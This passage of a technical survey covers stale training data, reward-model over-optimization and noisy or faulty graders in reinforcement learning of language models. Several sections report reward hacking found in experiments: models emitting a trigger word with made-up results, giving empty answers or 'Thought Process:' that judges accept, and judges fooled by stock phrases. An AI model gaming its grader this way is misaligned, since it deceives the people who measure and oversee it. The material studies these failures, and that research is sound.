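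Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO) multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the batch's effective share, measured relative to the share for fresh data. In the example, the effective share is 1.7 out of 4, so the learning rate falls by about a third. VCPO also subtracts a weighted average from each reward, instead of the plain group average. Answers with large ratios and large gradients count most in this average. This weighting makes the update vary as little as possible from batch to batch.

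The researchers compared VCPO with synchronous training on three tasks: Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), 500 held-out MATH problems, and the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where the model could use software tools. A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

| Task | Maximum age in updates | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
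| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The saving on AIME comes partly from a shorter run (220 steps instead of 300). The method remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old, although the speed gains levelled off at ten. Since it works partly by lowering the learning rate, the warning about postponed failure applies to it too, and a longer run could still collapse even though stability over a few hundred steps is encouraging.

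### Breaking up the drift

Xu and colleagues act on the direction of the updates. They compare each gradient with the one before by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. In synchronous training, the cosine is close to 0. When the model trained on old answers, the cosine moved away from 0 and fluctuated widely before the collapse, as one would expect if the model kept drifting the same way.

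The paper's method, Gradient Alignment Control (GAC), leaves an update unchanged while the cosine stays close to zero. When the cosine exceeds a threshold, GAC shrinks the part of the new gradient that repeats the previous direction. For example, with a threshold of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.3, it would keep a third of that part and all of the rest of the gradient. Above a higher threshold, it skips the update.

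The researchers trained three Qwen3 models and a Llama model on answers from 16 updates earlier, using either plain GRPO or GAC. Averaged across seven sets of maths problems, the models' scores with GRPO were 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points lower than with synchronous training. With GAC, every model scored within half a point of its synchronous result. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 53.8% with synchronous training, 48.0% with GRPO and 53.7% with GAC.

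Xu and colleagues regard a rising cosine as an early sign of collapse and probably a cause of it. In their run with answers 16 updates old, the cosine began to rise around step 80, about 70 steps before the collapse. Song and colleagues found much less warning near the stability threshold, where the cosine first fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped. This makes the cosine a less useful alarm and may also leave GAC less time to act, though Song and colleagues did not test GAC.

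### Tighter clipping for the stalest tokens

Yang and colleagues keep GRPO's clipping but vary its limits. Most tokens in a batch have nearly the same probability under both versions of the model, but a small share have changed a great deal, so a single limit is either too strict for most tokens or too loose for the rest. Their method, Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), finds the tenth of tokens whose probabilities have changed most and tightens the limit only for them. For a token just inside this group, the upper limit drops from 1.2 to about 1.1. For a token whose probability has changed twice as much (on a logarithmic scale), it drops to 1.04. SAT leaves alone any update that would bring a token back towards its old probability.

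The test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. When the system copied the model only every eight steps, plain GRPO collapsed after 429 steps, and GSPO, a variant with one ratio for the whole answer, collapsed after 424. SAT performed best when combined with GSPO and *routing replay*, which makes the training software reuse the parts of the model that were active when the model wrote the answer. This combination gave the best result in the test, solving 34.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 33.1% without SAT. The difference is about half a problem, since that year's AIME has only 30.

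These scores also hide the collapses, because they come from the best version saved during each run. Plain GRPO still scores 30.2%, even though its run later failed. In one run that the paper plots, accuracy peaked at about 34% and had fallen to about 14% by step 449.

### Throwing old answers away

Other remedies keep the data fresh, for example through a short retraining cycle like Cursor's for its coding assistant, or through a filter that discards old answers. Li and colleagues designed such a filter after examining how answers age while they are being written and while they wait to be used. If version 100 of a model writes an answer, the trainer has reached version 104 when the answer is complete, and the answer is used at version 110, it is ten updates old, with four from writing and six from waiting. In the researchers' unfiltered runs, waiting times grew whenever the model produced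 answers faster than the trainer could use them, and such a backlog adds staleness without speeding up training.

Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness (PACE) discards answers according to the size of the backlog. If the pool holds 150 answers and the target is 100, a third are surplus, so the filter gradually moves the share it discards towards a third. When the pool shrinks to its target, the discarding tapers off.

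Li and colleagues warn that the obvious rule, discarding the oldest answers first, may remove a disproportionate share of the hardest problems, because these tend to need long answers, which age more while the model is writing them. Training would then tilt towards easy problems with short answers. The timing fault would have made the feedback selective, since the length of the model's own answers would determine which marks never reach it.

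PACE therefore ranks answers by more than age. When a new copy of the model arrives in the middle of an answer, PACE calculates how probable the text written so far is under that copy. If the probabilities have barely changed, the time spent writing counts for little in the ranking, but waiting time always counts in full. Across six sets of maths problems, PACE raised average accuracy by 18.7% over unfiltered asynchronous training in the same time and matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

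The published results do not show which of these remedies is best. In the main experiments, each team compared its method with older ones but not with the other three. The teams also define lag differently. Yang and colleagues use the interval between copies, Xu and colleagues the age of the answers, and Huang and colleagues the maximum age the system allows. Even a shared definition would not make the tests comparable, because Song's group found that the same interval can be safe at one learning rate and ruin training at another. A fair comparison would have to tune the learning rate separately for each method and continue every run well past the point where plain GRPO collapses.

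## Reward models that fall behind the model they score

Unlike the answer key in the maths experiments, a reward model can become stale as the policy changes, even when the policy's answers are kept fresh. This happens because of how developers train the reward model.

### How human choices become scores

Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model R gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

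$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. If an annotator picks A, the update pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, the probability the model gave to B, while a choice of B pushes them closer together with a strength of 0.73. These updates cancel out on average when 73% of annotators pick A, so with enough data the scores come to match the real split of opinion.

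The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a comparison gives the reward model no information about a fault that both answers share equally.

### Scores outside the training range

The annotators' comparisons cover only the kinds of answers the policy was writing at the time, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score any other kind. For example, if annotators preferred 200-word letters to 50-word ones, the reward model may learn that longer is better and give its highest score to a 3,000-word letter, even though annotators compared no letters that long.

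Anthropic ran into this problem while building an early chat assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that reward models trained on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out data of the same kind. When such a model gave an answer a 73% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 73% of the time. But the company's reward models also scored a fluent answer about US presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, far higher than an honest reply that the assistant didn't know. People had written both answers by hand, while all the training examples came from language models, which may explain the mistake.

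Accuracy also fell when both answers in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and their scores are close together. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), likewise attributes the miscalibration to training data from the initial model, which rarely wrote anything that deserved a high score. As a policy improves, it therefore produces more of the answers that its reward model scores least accurately.

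### Weekly comparisons at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic collected its helpfulness comparisons in three stages. The first 44,000 came from a 52-billion-parameter model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Another 52,000 came from a system that usually wrote 16 answers and showed annotators the ones that an early reward model scored highest. In the last stage, annotators chatted with models that had been through reinforcement learning, which added 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks. Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy roughly once a week during this stage.

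The new comparisons supplied the high-quality examples that the earlier data lacked, and annotators clearly preferred the resulting assistant. But the annotators had probably become better at the work, and the later models had more training data, so the researchers also ran controlled experiments with dataset size held fixed. These experiments supported their conclusion that the fresh data helped.

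Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further training without fresh data, and they found serious failures when the policy reached much higher scores. To measure the problem, they split their older comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score it. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both models' scores showed broadly similar improvement in the policy. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same annotators and the same versions of the policy, so the second reward model likely shares many of the first one's errors.

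Meta refreshed its data on a larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and Meta switched to better versions of the model to write the answers as those versions became available. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites the Anthropic and Llama 2 projects as evidence that repeated rounds can significantly improve a model. It attributes the benefit to the new data covering answers that would otherwise lie outside the reward model's training data.

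As the model improved across the Llama 2 batches, annotators also gave fewer strong preferences and far more often rated pairs as nearly equal or said they were unsure.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training a policy against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives. True quality usually rises too at first, then falls as the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

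The standard way to study this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the method, a large "gold" reward model stands in for the human annotators. Researchers train a much smaller proxy reward model on its choices, then train the policy against the proxy. They can then score any answer with both models, which would be impossibly slow with people. They plot the scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. According to *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), the true reward in Gao et al.'s experiments first increased and then decreased as training continued. Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

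Over-optimization also happens in products that refresh their reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, and collected new comparisons and user data between versions. The reward model was meant to stand in for user engagement, which Meta could measure only after releasing a model.

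On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred version 12's answers to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day test with randomly chosen users, engagement per active user then fell by 2.9%, while the share of users who engaged barely changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the model to give answers that the reward model scored unreliably.

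Meta now treats a wide gap between the two figures as a warning and keeps the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, ideally near 60%. The next three versions followed this rule and raised engagement again. Three successes are weak evidence for a precise limit, and engagement is the company's goal, so raising it doesn't prove that the conversations were good for users. But the case does show that refreshing the reward model every month or so doesn't prevent the problem if the policy moves too far within a single round.

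### What to carry over between rounds

A developer who repeats the cycle has to decide what to keep from earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the options using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the choices. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

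In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence with every way of combining comparison data, provided that the policy restarted from its original version each time. This was true even when the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons. The first proxy had also learned from 1,000, so the improvement came from using newer data rather than more of it.

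More data also helped. The best proxies were trained on the comparisons from all rounds, which totaled 4,000 by the end. A mixed sample of 1,000 from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, which suggests that much of the advantage of pooling comes from the larger dataset. However, pooling means that training the reward model takes more compute with every round.

Keeping old reward models was less useful than keeping old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the proxy reward models so far, and separately tried averaging their parameters. With small proxies, neither method clearly beat using the newest proxy alone. With larger proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling the data.

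The choice of starting policy mattered most for recovery. Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable option, although it discards whatever the policy has learned. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had also become less varied, which gave later training less variety to learn from. A compromise was to start each round from a blend of the policy's parameters at the start and end of the previous round. This improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

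Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Comparing only average scores could also hide a mismatch between the proxy and gold models. When the researchers compared the full score distributions, they found that the gap widened again in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the simulated annotator's labels were not affected by fatigue or changes of opinion. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the number of rounds after which gains level off.

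### Verifiers and stronger models

A grader that was never trained on comparisons can also lose accuracy. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that judge a solution without seeing an answer key. Such a verifier reads the problem and the solution, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The researchers used 15 models both to write solutions and to check them, and marked the verdicts against reliable answers.

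One verifier, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice. When a strong model overlooks a case early on, the rest of its solution tends to follow consistently from the mistake.

A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so the total number of false positives may not rise. If the weaker model gets 50 of every 100 solutions wrong, the verifier passes 16 of those. If the stronger model gets only 10 wrong, the verifier passes about 8. But in training, the verifier would then reward most of the stronger model's remaining mistakes and do little to correct them.

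A better verifier only partly solves the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was hardly better than a 7-billion-parameter verifier at filtering out errors when strong models wrote the solutions. Verifiers may also reject correct solutions to harder problems, because they tend to solve the problem themselves for comparison and their own solution can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite false-negative rates from the same study of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

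The drop from 68% to 17% is between two different models, neither of which was being trained against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat it as indirect evidence that verifiers get worse during reinforcement learning. They also cite direct evidence that a fixed reward model scoring individual reasoning steps lost accuracy as the policy trained. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training.

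### How often to refresh

Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence, so the second unit of reward adds three times as much divergence as the first. A policy trained for high scores will leave the range its reward model was trained on faster as training goes on, and the developer may need fresh comparisons sooner later in training than at the start.

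Those later comparisons also need more votes. If a share p of people prefers the better of two answers, a developer needs about 1/(p − 0.5)² votes for that answer's lead to exceed two standard errors.

| Difference in score | People who prefer the better answer | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about 19 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 67 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,600 |

A reward model combines evidence from many pairs, so it doesn't need this many votes on each, but small differences still take far more labels to detect than large ones. Anthropic's last stage averaged about 4,400 comparisons a week, and Llama 2's programme averaged more than 70,000. Very short intervals split the same labelling budget into smaller batches, which is another reason to pool old and new data. Wolf and colleagues kept the length of a round fixed, so their results don't show how long it should be.

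Refreshing a reward model can also preserve a mistake. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a reward model can memorize wrong labels and pass the errors on to the policy. To address this, it uses a small set of carefully checked labels to estimate how likely each remaining label is to be wrong.

If annotators make the same mistake every week, new comparisons will repeat it. Anthropic's annotators, for instance, often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Once training against the reward model has led the policy to put such links in every answer, both answers in a new pair will contain them, so the annotators' choice can no longer show whether the links are good or bad. Older comparisons in which only one answer had a link can still show this, but only if the annotators judged them correctly. Comparing the new policy's answers with an earlier version's would again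 give pairs that differ in their links, and people who check whether the links work could then label those pairs correctly.

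## Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

Developers rarely know how many mistakes their annotators or reward models make, or which judgments are wrong. To measure the effect of such mistakes, researchers take a task with a reliable grader, such as arithmetic, and deliberately add errors to the rewards. They train a model on these rewards, then use the reliable grader to check what it has learned.

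### How much signal a faulty grader leaves

Two rates describe a grader that gives only 1 or 0. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference between them is Youden's index, J:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts every answer has a J of 0, even when 90% of the answers, and therefore 90% of its verdicts, are correct.

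J matters because training compares answers with each other. On average, a right answer earns a reward equal to the TPR and a wrong answer earns one equal to the FPR. If a share s of the answers is right, the average reward in the group is FPR + J × s. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, leaves

$$\text{right answer: } J(1-s) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong answer: } -J s$$

The faulty grader has multiplied both of these values by J, since they would be 1 − s and −s with a perfect grader. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and point out that it depends on the errors being random, with the same two rates for every problem and every answer.

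The table applies the formula to four graders when half of the answers are right.

| TPR | FPR | J | Right answer, relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The grader with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 keeps 70% of the signal. The one with rates of 0.5 and 0.5 is random, so it favours neither right nor wrong answers. The last grader makes wrong answers more likely, although 45% of its verdicts are correct.

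GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also depends on the errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers as J divided by this standard deviation. For the grader with a J of 0.7, the gap is about 70% of a perfect grader's when half the answers are right but only about 47% when one in ten is right, so the same error rates slow learning more on hard problems.

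### Learning, drift or reversal

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during training. In its simplest form, with η for the learning rate and σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive while the model gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, the model drifts without improving on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers gradually replace right ones. The size of J affects only the speed, so a noisy grader with a positive J should eventually bring the model to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The equation also predicts no change when p is 1, because the model then gives no right answers to reinforce.

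To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program the model wrote against unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved |
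|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row, and a J only slightly below zero was enough to ruin the model. The researchers suspect that a second fault contributed. As the model got worse, it may have written longer answers that hit the length limit, and the software gave those answers a reward of zero even when they were on the right track. That would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

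The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't confirm that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy. The prediction also changes if the developer adds a KL penalty, because the model then settles where the effects of the rewards and the penalty balance. That point depends on J, so more training would not close the gap.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The difference is only 1.4 percentage points and comes from a single pair of settings, but the formula for the gap could explain it. If a model gets 10% of its answers right, the grader that rejects 70% of right answers rewards only 3% of all answers. Rewards this rare have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it produces a large gap of about 1.76. The grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards 73% of all answers, and its gap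 is about 0.68. For groups of eight, as in the experiment, the same calculation gives gaps of about 0.76 and 0.60.

Once the model gets more than half of its answers right, false negatives do more harm than false positives. The models in this experiment stayed well below that accuracy. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which used models that process both images and text to supply the rewards, also found that false positives lowered final scores more than false negatives did.

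### Tolerance and its limits

Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B on maths. Its accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. Flipping 40% of the rewards gives a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, so J was only 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped just 30%, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

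*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The researchers randomly picked some groups of answers to the same problem and flipped every test result in them. They then measured the average reward on 90 other problems, using the correct test results. With up to 20% of groups flipped, the average stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without flipping. It was two points below that 89.0% at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

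The researchers warn that these figures do not establish a safe level of noise. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. The model also lost a quarter of a point of reward whenever it failed to put its program in a code block, and the noise did not affect this penalty. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning the format.

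Flipping every reward in a group is also a mild kind of error. If the correct advantages of four answers are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the flip turns them into −1, +1, +1 and −1, so the update is the exact opposite of the correct one. If this happens to one group in five, the flipped group cancels one of the four correct groups on average, which leaves 60% of the signal.

Flipping results one answer at a time does more damage than flipping them one group at a time, because it changes which answers look best within a group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the results by group, the best score fell by less than one point. It fell by 3.6 points when they flipped the same share by answer, and by 4.6 when they flipped individual test results. Most of these settings had only one or two runs.

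The group method also removes the difference between false positives and false negatives. If a grader accepts every answer in a group, including the wrong ones, every answer gets a 1 and the group has no effect on training. If it rejects every answer, including the right ones, every answer gets a 0, with the same result. These experiments therefore can't show which kind of error does more harm in other settings.

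*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes earlier reports that models could learn about as well from an entirely wrong answer key as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong keys and found correct answers among them. They tried to build their own wrong key from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of those answers were right, according to Gupta and Joshi, because some reference answers were incomplete and the checking software had missed some equivalent forms.

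Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers from the wrong answer key and found that models trained on it did 8–10% worse on maths tests than models trained on a correct key. Methods designed to handle noisy rewards did no better than basic GRPO. In a second task, which involved turning questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

The two studies tested different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time the model was given a problem, so a problem with reversed rewards on one pass would probably get correct ones on the next. Zhu and Kang used incorrect entries in the answer key, which stayed wrong throughout training. These entries were also mistakes the model tended to make, so it could repeat them and be rewarded.

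The effect of wrong rewards also depends on details of the training method. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points. Gupta and Joshi also warn in their survey that 44 of the 46 studies in which researchers trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Llama's collapse at 30% noise is a reason not to assume that other models are as tolerant.

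A developer who knows a grader's error rates might correct the rewards by subtracting the FPR and dividing by J, but Cai and colleagues note that GRPO's normalization cancels this correction if the developer applies it first. They therefore apply their corrections after the normalization, and one of them needs only the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real graders, but that the false-negative correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong keys, even with the true error rates.

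### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Random errors occur at the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change as the model learns to cause or avoid them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these exactly, so the researchers could record the true accuracy alongside the faulty grader's reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a variant of GRPO. The accuracy figures in the table come from Gupta and Joshi's summary of the study.

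| Error added to the grader | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% accuracy |
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower learning, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula style | Slower learning, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Accuracy stalls below the clean level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
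| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

The model could adapt to the grader that rejected one formula style by writing formulas differently. After that, its right answers earned rewards and it learned normally. In a more extreme version, the grader rejected every right answer in English, and the model began to answer in Chinese.

By about step 50, the grader that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. Nearly all rewards were then identical, so training stopped improving the model before it had learned to give exact answers.

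The two trigger words had such different effects because only "python" replaced the model's usual working. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then worked through the sum as before, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054. The code-style answers always earned a 1, while ordinary working earned a 1 only when it was right. Each update therefore made ordinary working less likely, until the model had almost stopped using it.

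J would not have predicted this collapse. The grader accepted every right answer, so its TPR was 1 and J could not fall below zero. If, say, 1% of wrong answers contained "python" at the start of training, J would have been 0.99, close to perfect. A grader that randomly rejects half of all right answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of only 0.5, but it mostly delays learning.

How often the trigger appeared at the start, multiplied by how much it raised an answer's advantage, mattered more in the experiments. Egashira and colleagues call the second quantity the conditional advantage. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy followed the product of the two, and that the model did not exploit a trigger that was rewarded only half the time. A simple calculation suggests why. With that trigger, a code-style answer that is almost always wrong receives a reward of about 0.5 on average,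 so ordinary working gets more reward as soon as it is right more than half the time.

A grader that makes more errors can do less harm. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse when the grader accepted wrong answers on one side of the correct number, but accuracy only stalled when it accepted them on both sides, even though it then made more errors. This may be because when errors fall on both sides, the correct number is still the safest target, whereas when they fall on one side, the model can earn more reward by aiming away from it.

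Adding some correct rewards helps, but it may take a lot of them. Gupta and Joshi report that using the exact checker at every tenth step was enough to keep learning from stalling, though it was still delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use the checker at every second step, and the model still produced the trigger.

Other experiments in the survey found similar behaviour with flaws that nobody had planted. One language model used as a judge tended to accept any answer that opened like reasoning. When another model was trained against this judge, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" and nothing useful. With a different judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

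False positives do not always lead to this. In a study of programming problems with incomplete unit tests, wrong programs that passed the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The rewards for wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the model had apparently not found a general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### How often real graders are wrong

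Gupta and Joshi also collected error rates for graders that developers use in practice. The table lists three graders for which their survey reports both kinds of error. J is calculated from the two rates.

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
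| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Such checkers recognize 86% to 93% of right answers on average in maths, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. They can also accept wrong answers. One set-up accepted any whole number off by one if the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

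Unit tests more often err in the other direction, by passing wrong programs, because a few tests cannot cover everything a program should do. The original tests for a popular set of Python problems passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger set also had faults. One researcher used a program to search for weaknesses in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. In 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. Replacement tests written by language models were defective 61.9% of the time, usually because they rejected the correct repair.

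Language models that act as judges tend to accept answers they should reject, and some are easy to fool. In one test that replaced answers with a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, average false-positive rates were 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests because they tend to make the same mistakes, and nine leading models gave about as much independent information as two.

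The answer key may also contain errors. The survey cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known programming test, and in 62% of a sample of database questions.

None of the three graders in the table has a J near zero, so if their errors were random, they would slow learning but not reverse it. The error rates don't show how many of the false positives a model could learn to produce, and most of the rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, not on the answers of a model in training.

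Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their experiment with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B reached a best score of 87.1%, compared with 90.0% when the real tests supplied the rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 70.4% early on and then declined to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the programs the smaller judge accepted were more often wrong. Each judge was used in one run and scored a different model's answers, so the runs don't show which property of the smaller judge caused the decline.

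### Random rewards that improved a model

A grader that tosses a coin has a J of zero and should not improve a model on average. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, it raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. But according to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the 2025 study *Spurious Rewards* found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model's gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a newer competition.

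*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which can favour habits the model already has. With the usual limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 10% can rise only to 12% before clipping applies, while one at 90% never reaches the limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The updates could therefore strengthen the model's most common ways of working even if the rewards are random. For Qwen2.5-Math, one of these is to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to suit maths problems.

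*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, finding that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything. Under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. According to other researchers, the paper's explanation is that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce a mistake. Gupta and Joshi say the paper also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

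The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. In another study that the survey cites, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of the text of each, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. If the model had memorized many of the problems, almost any further training might have helped it recall the answers. On a set of new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

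Memorization can't explain everything, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated their own arithmetic problems and still found gains from random rewards. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main training on general text and one from slightly later, when its developers had begun to add carefully chosen, task-focused data. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers gave the answers random rewards. They then trained each version on each set, 16 times per combination.

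| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
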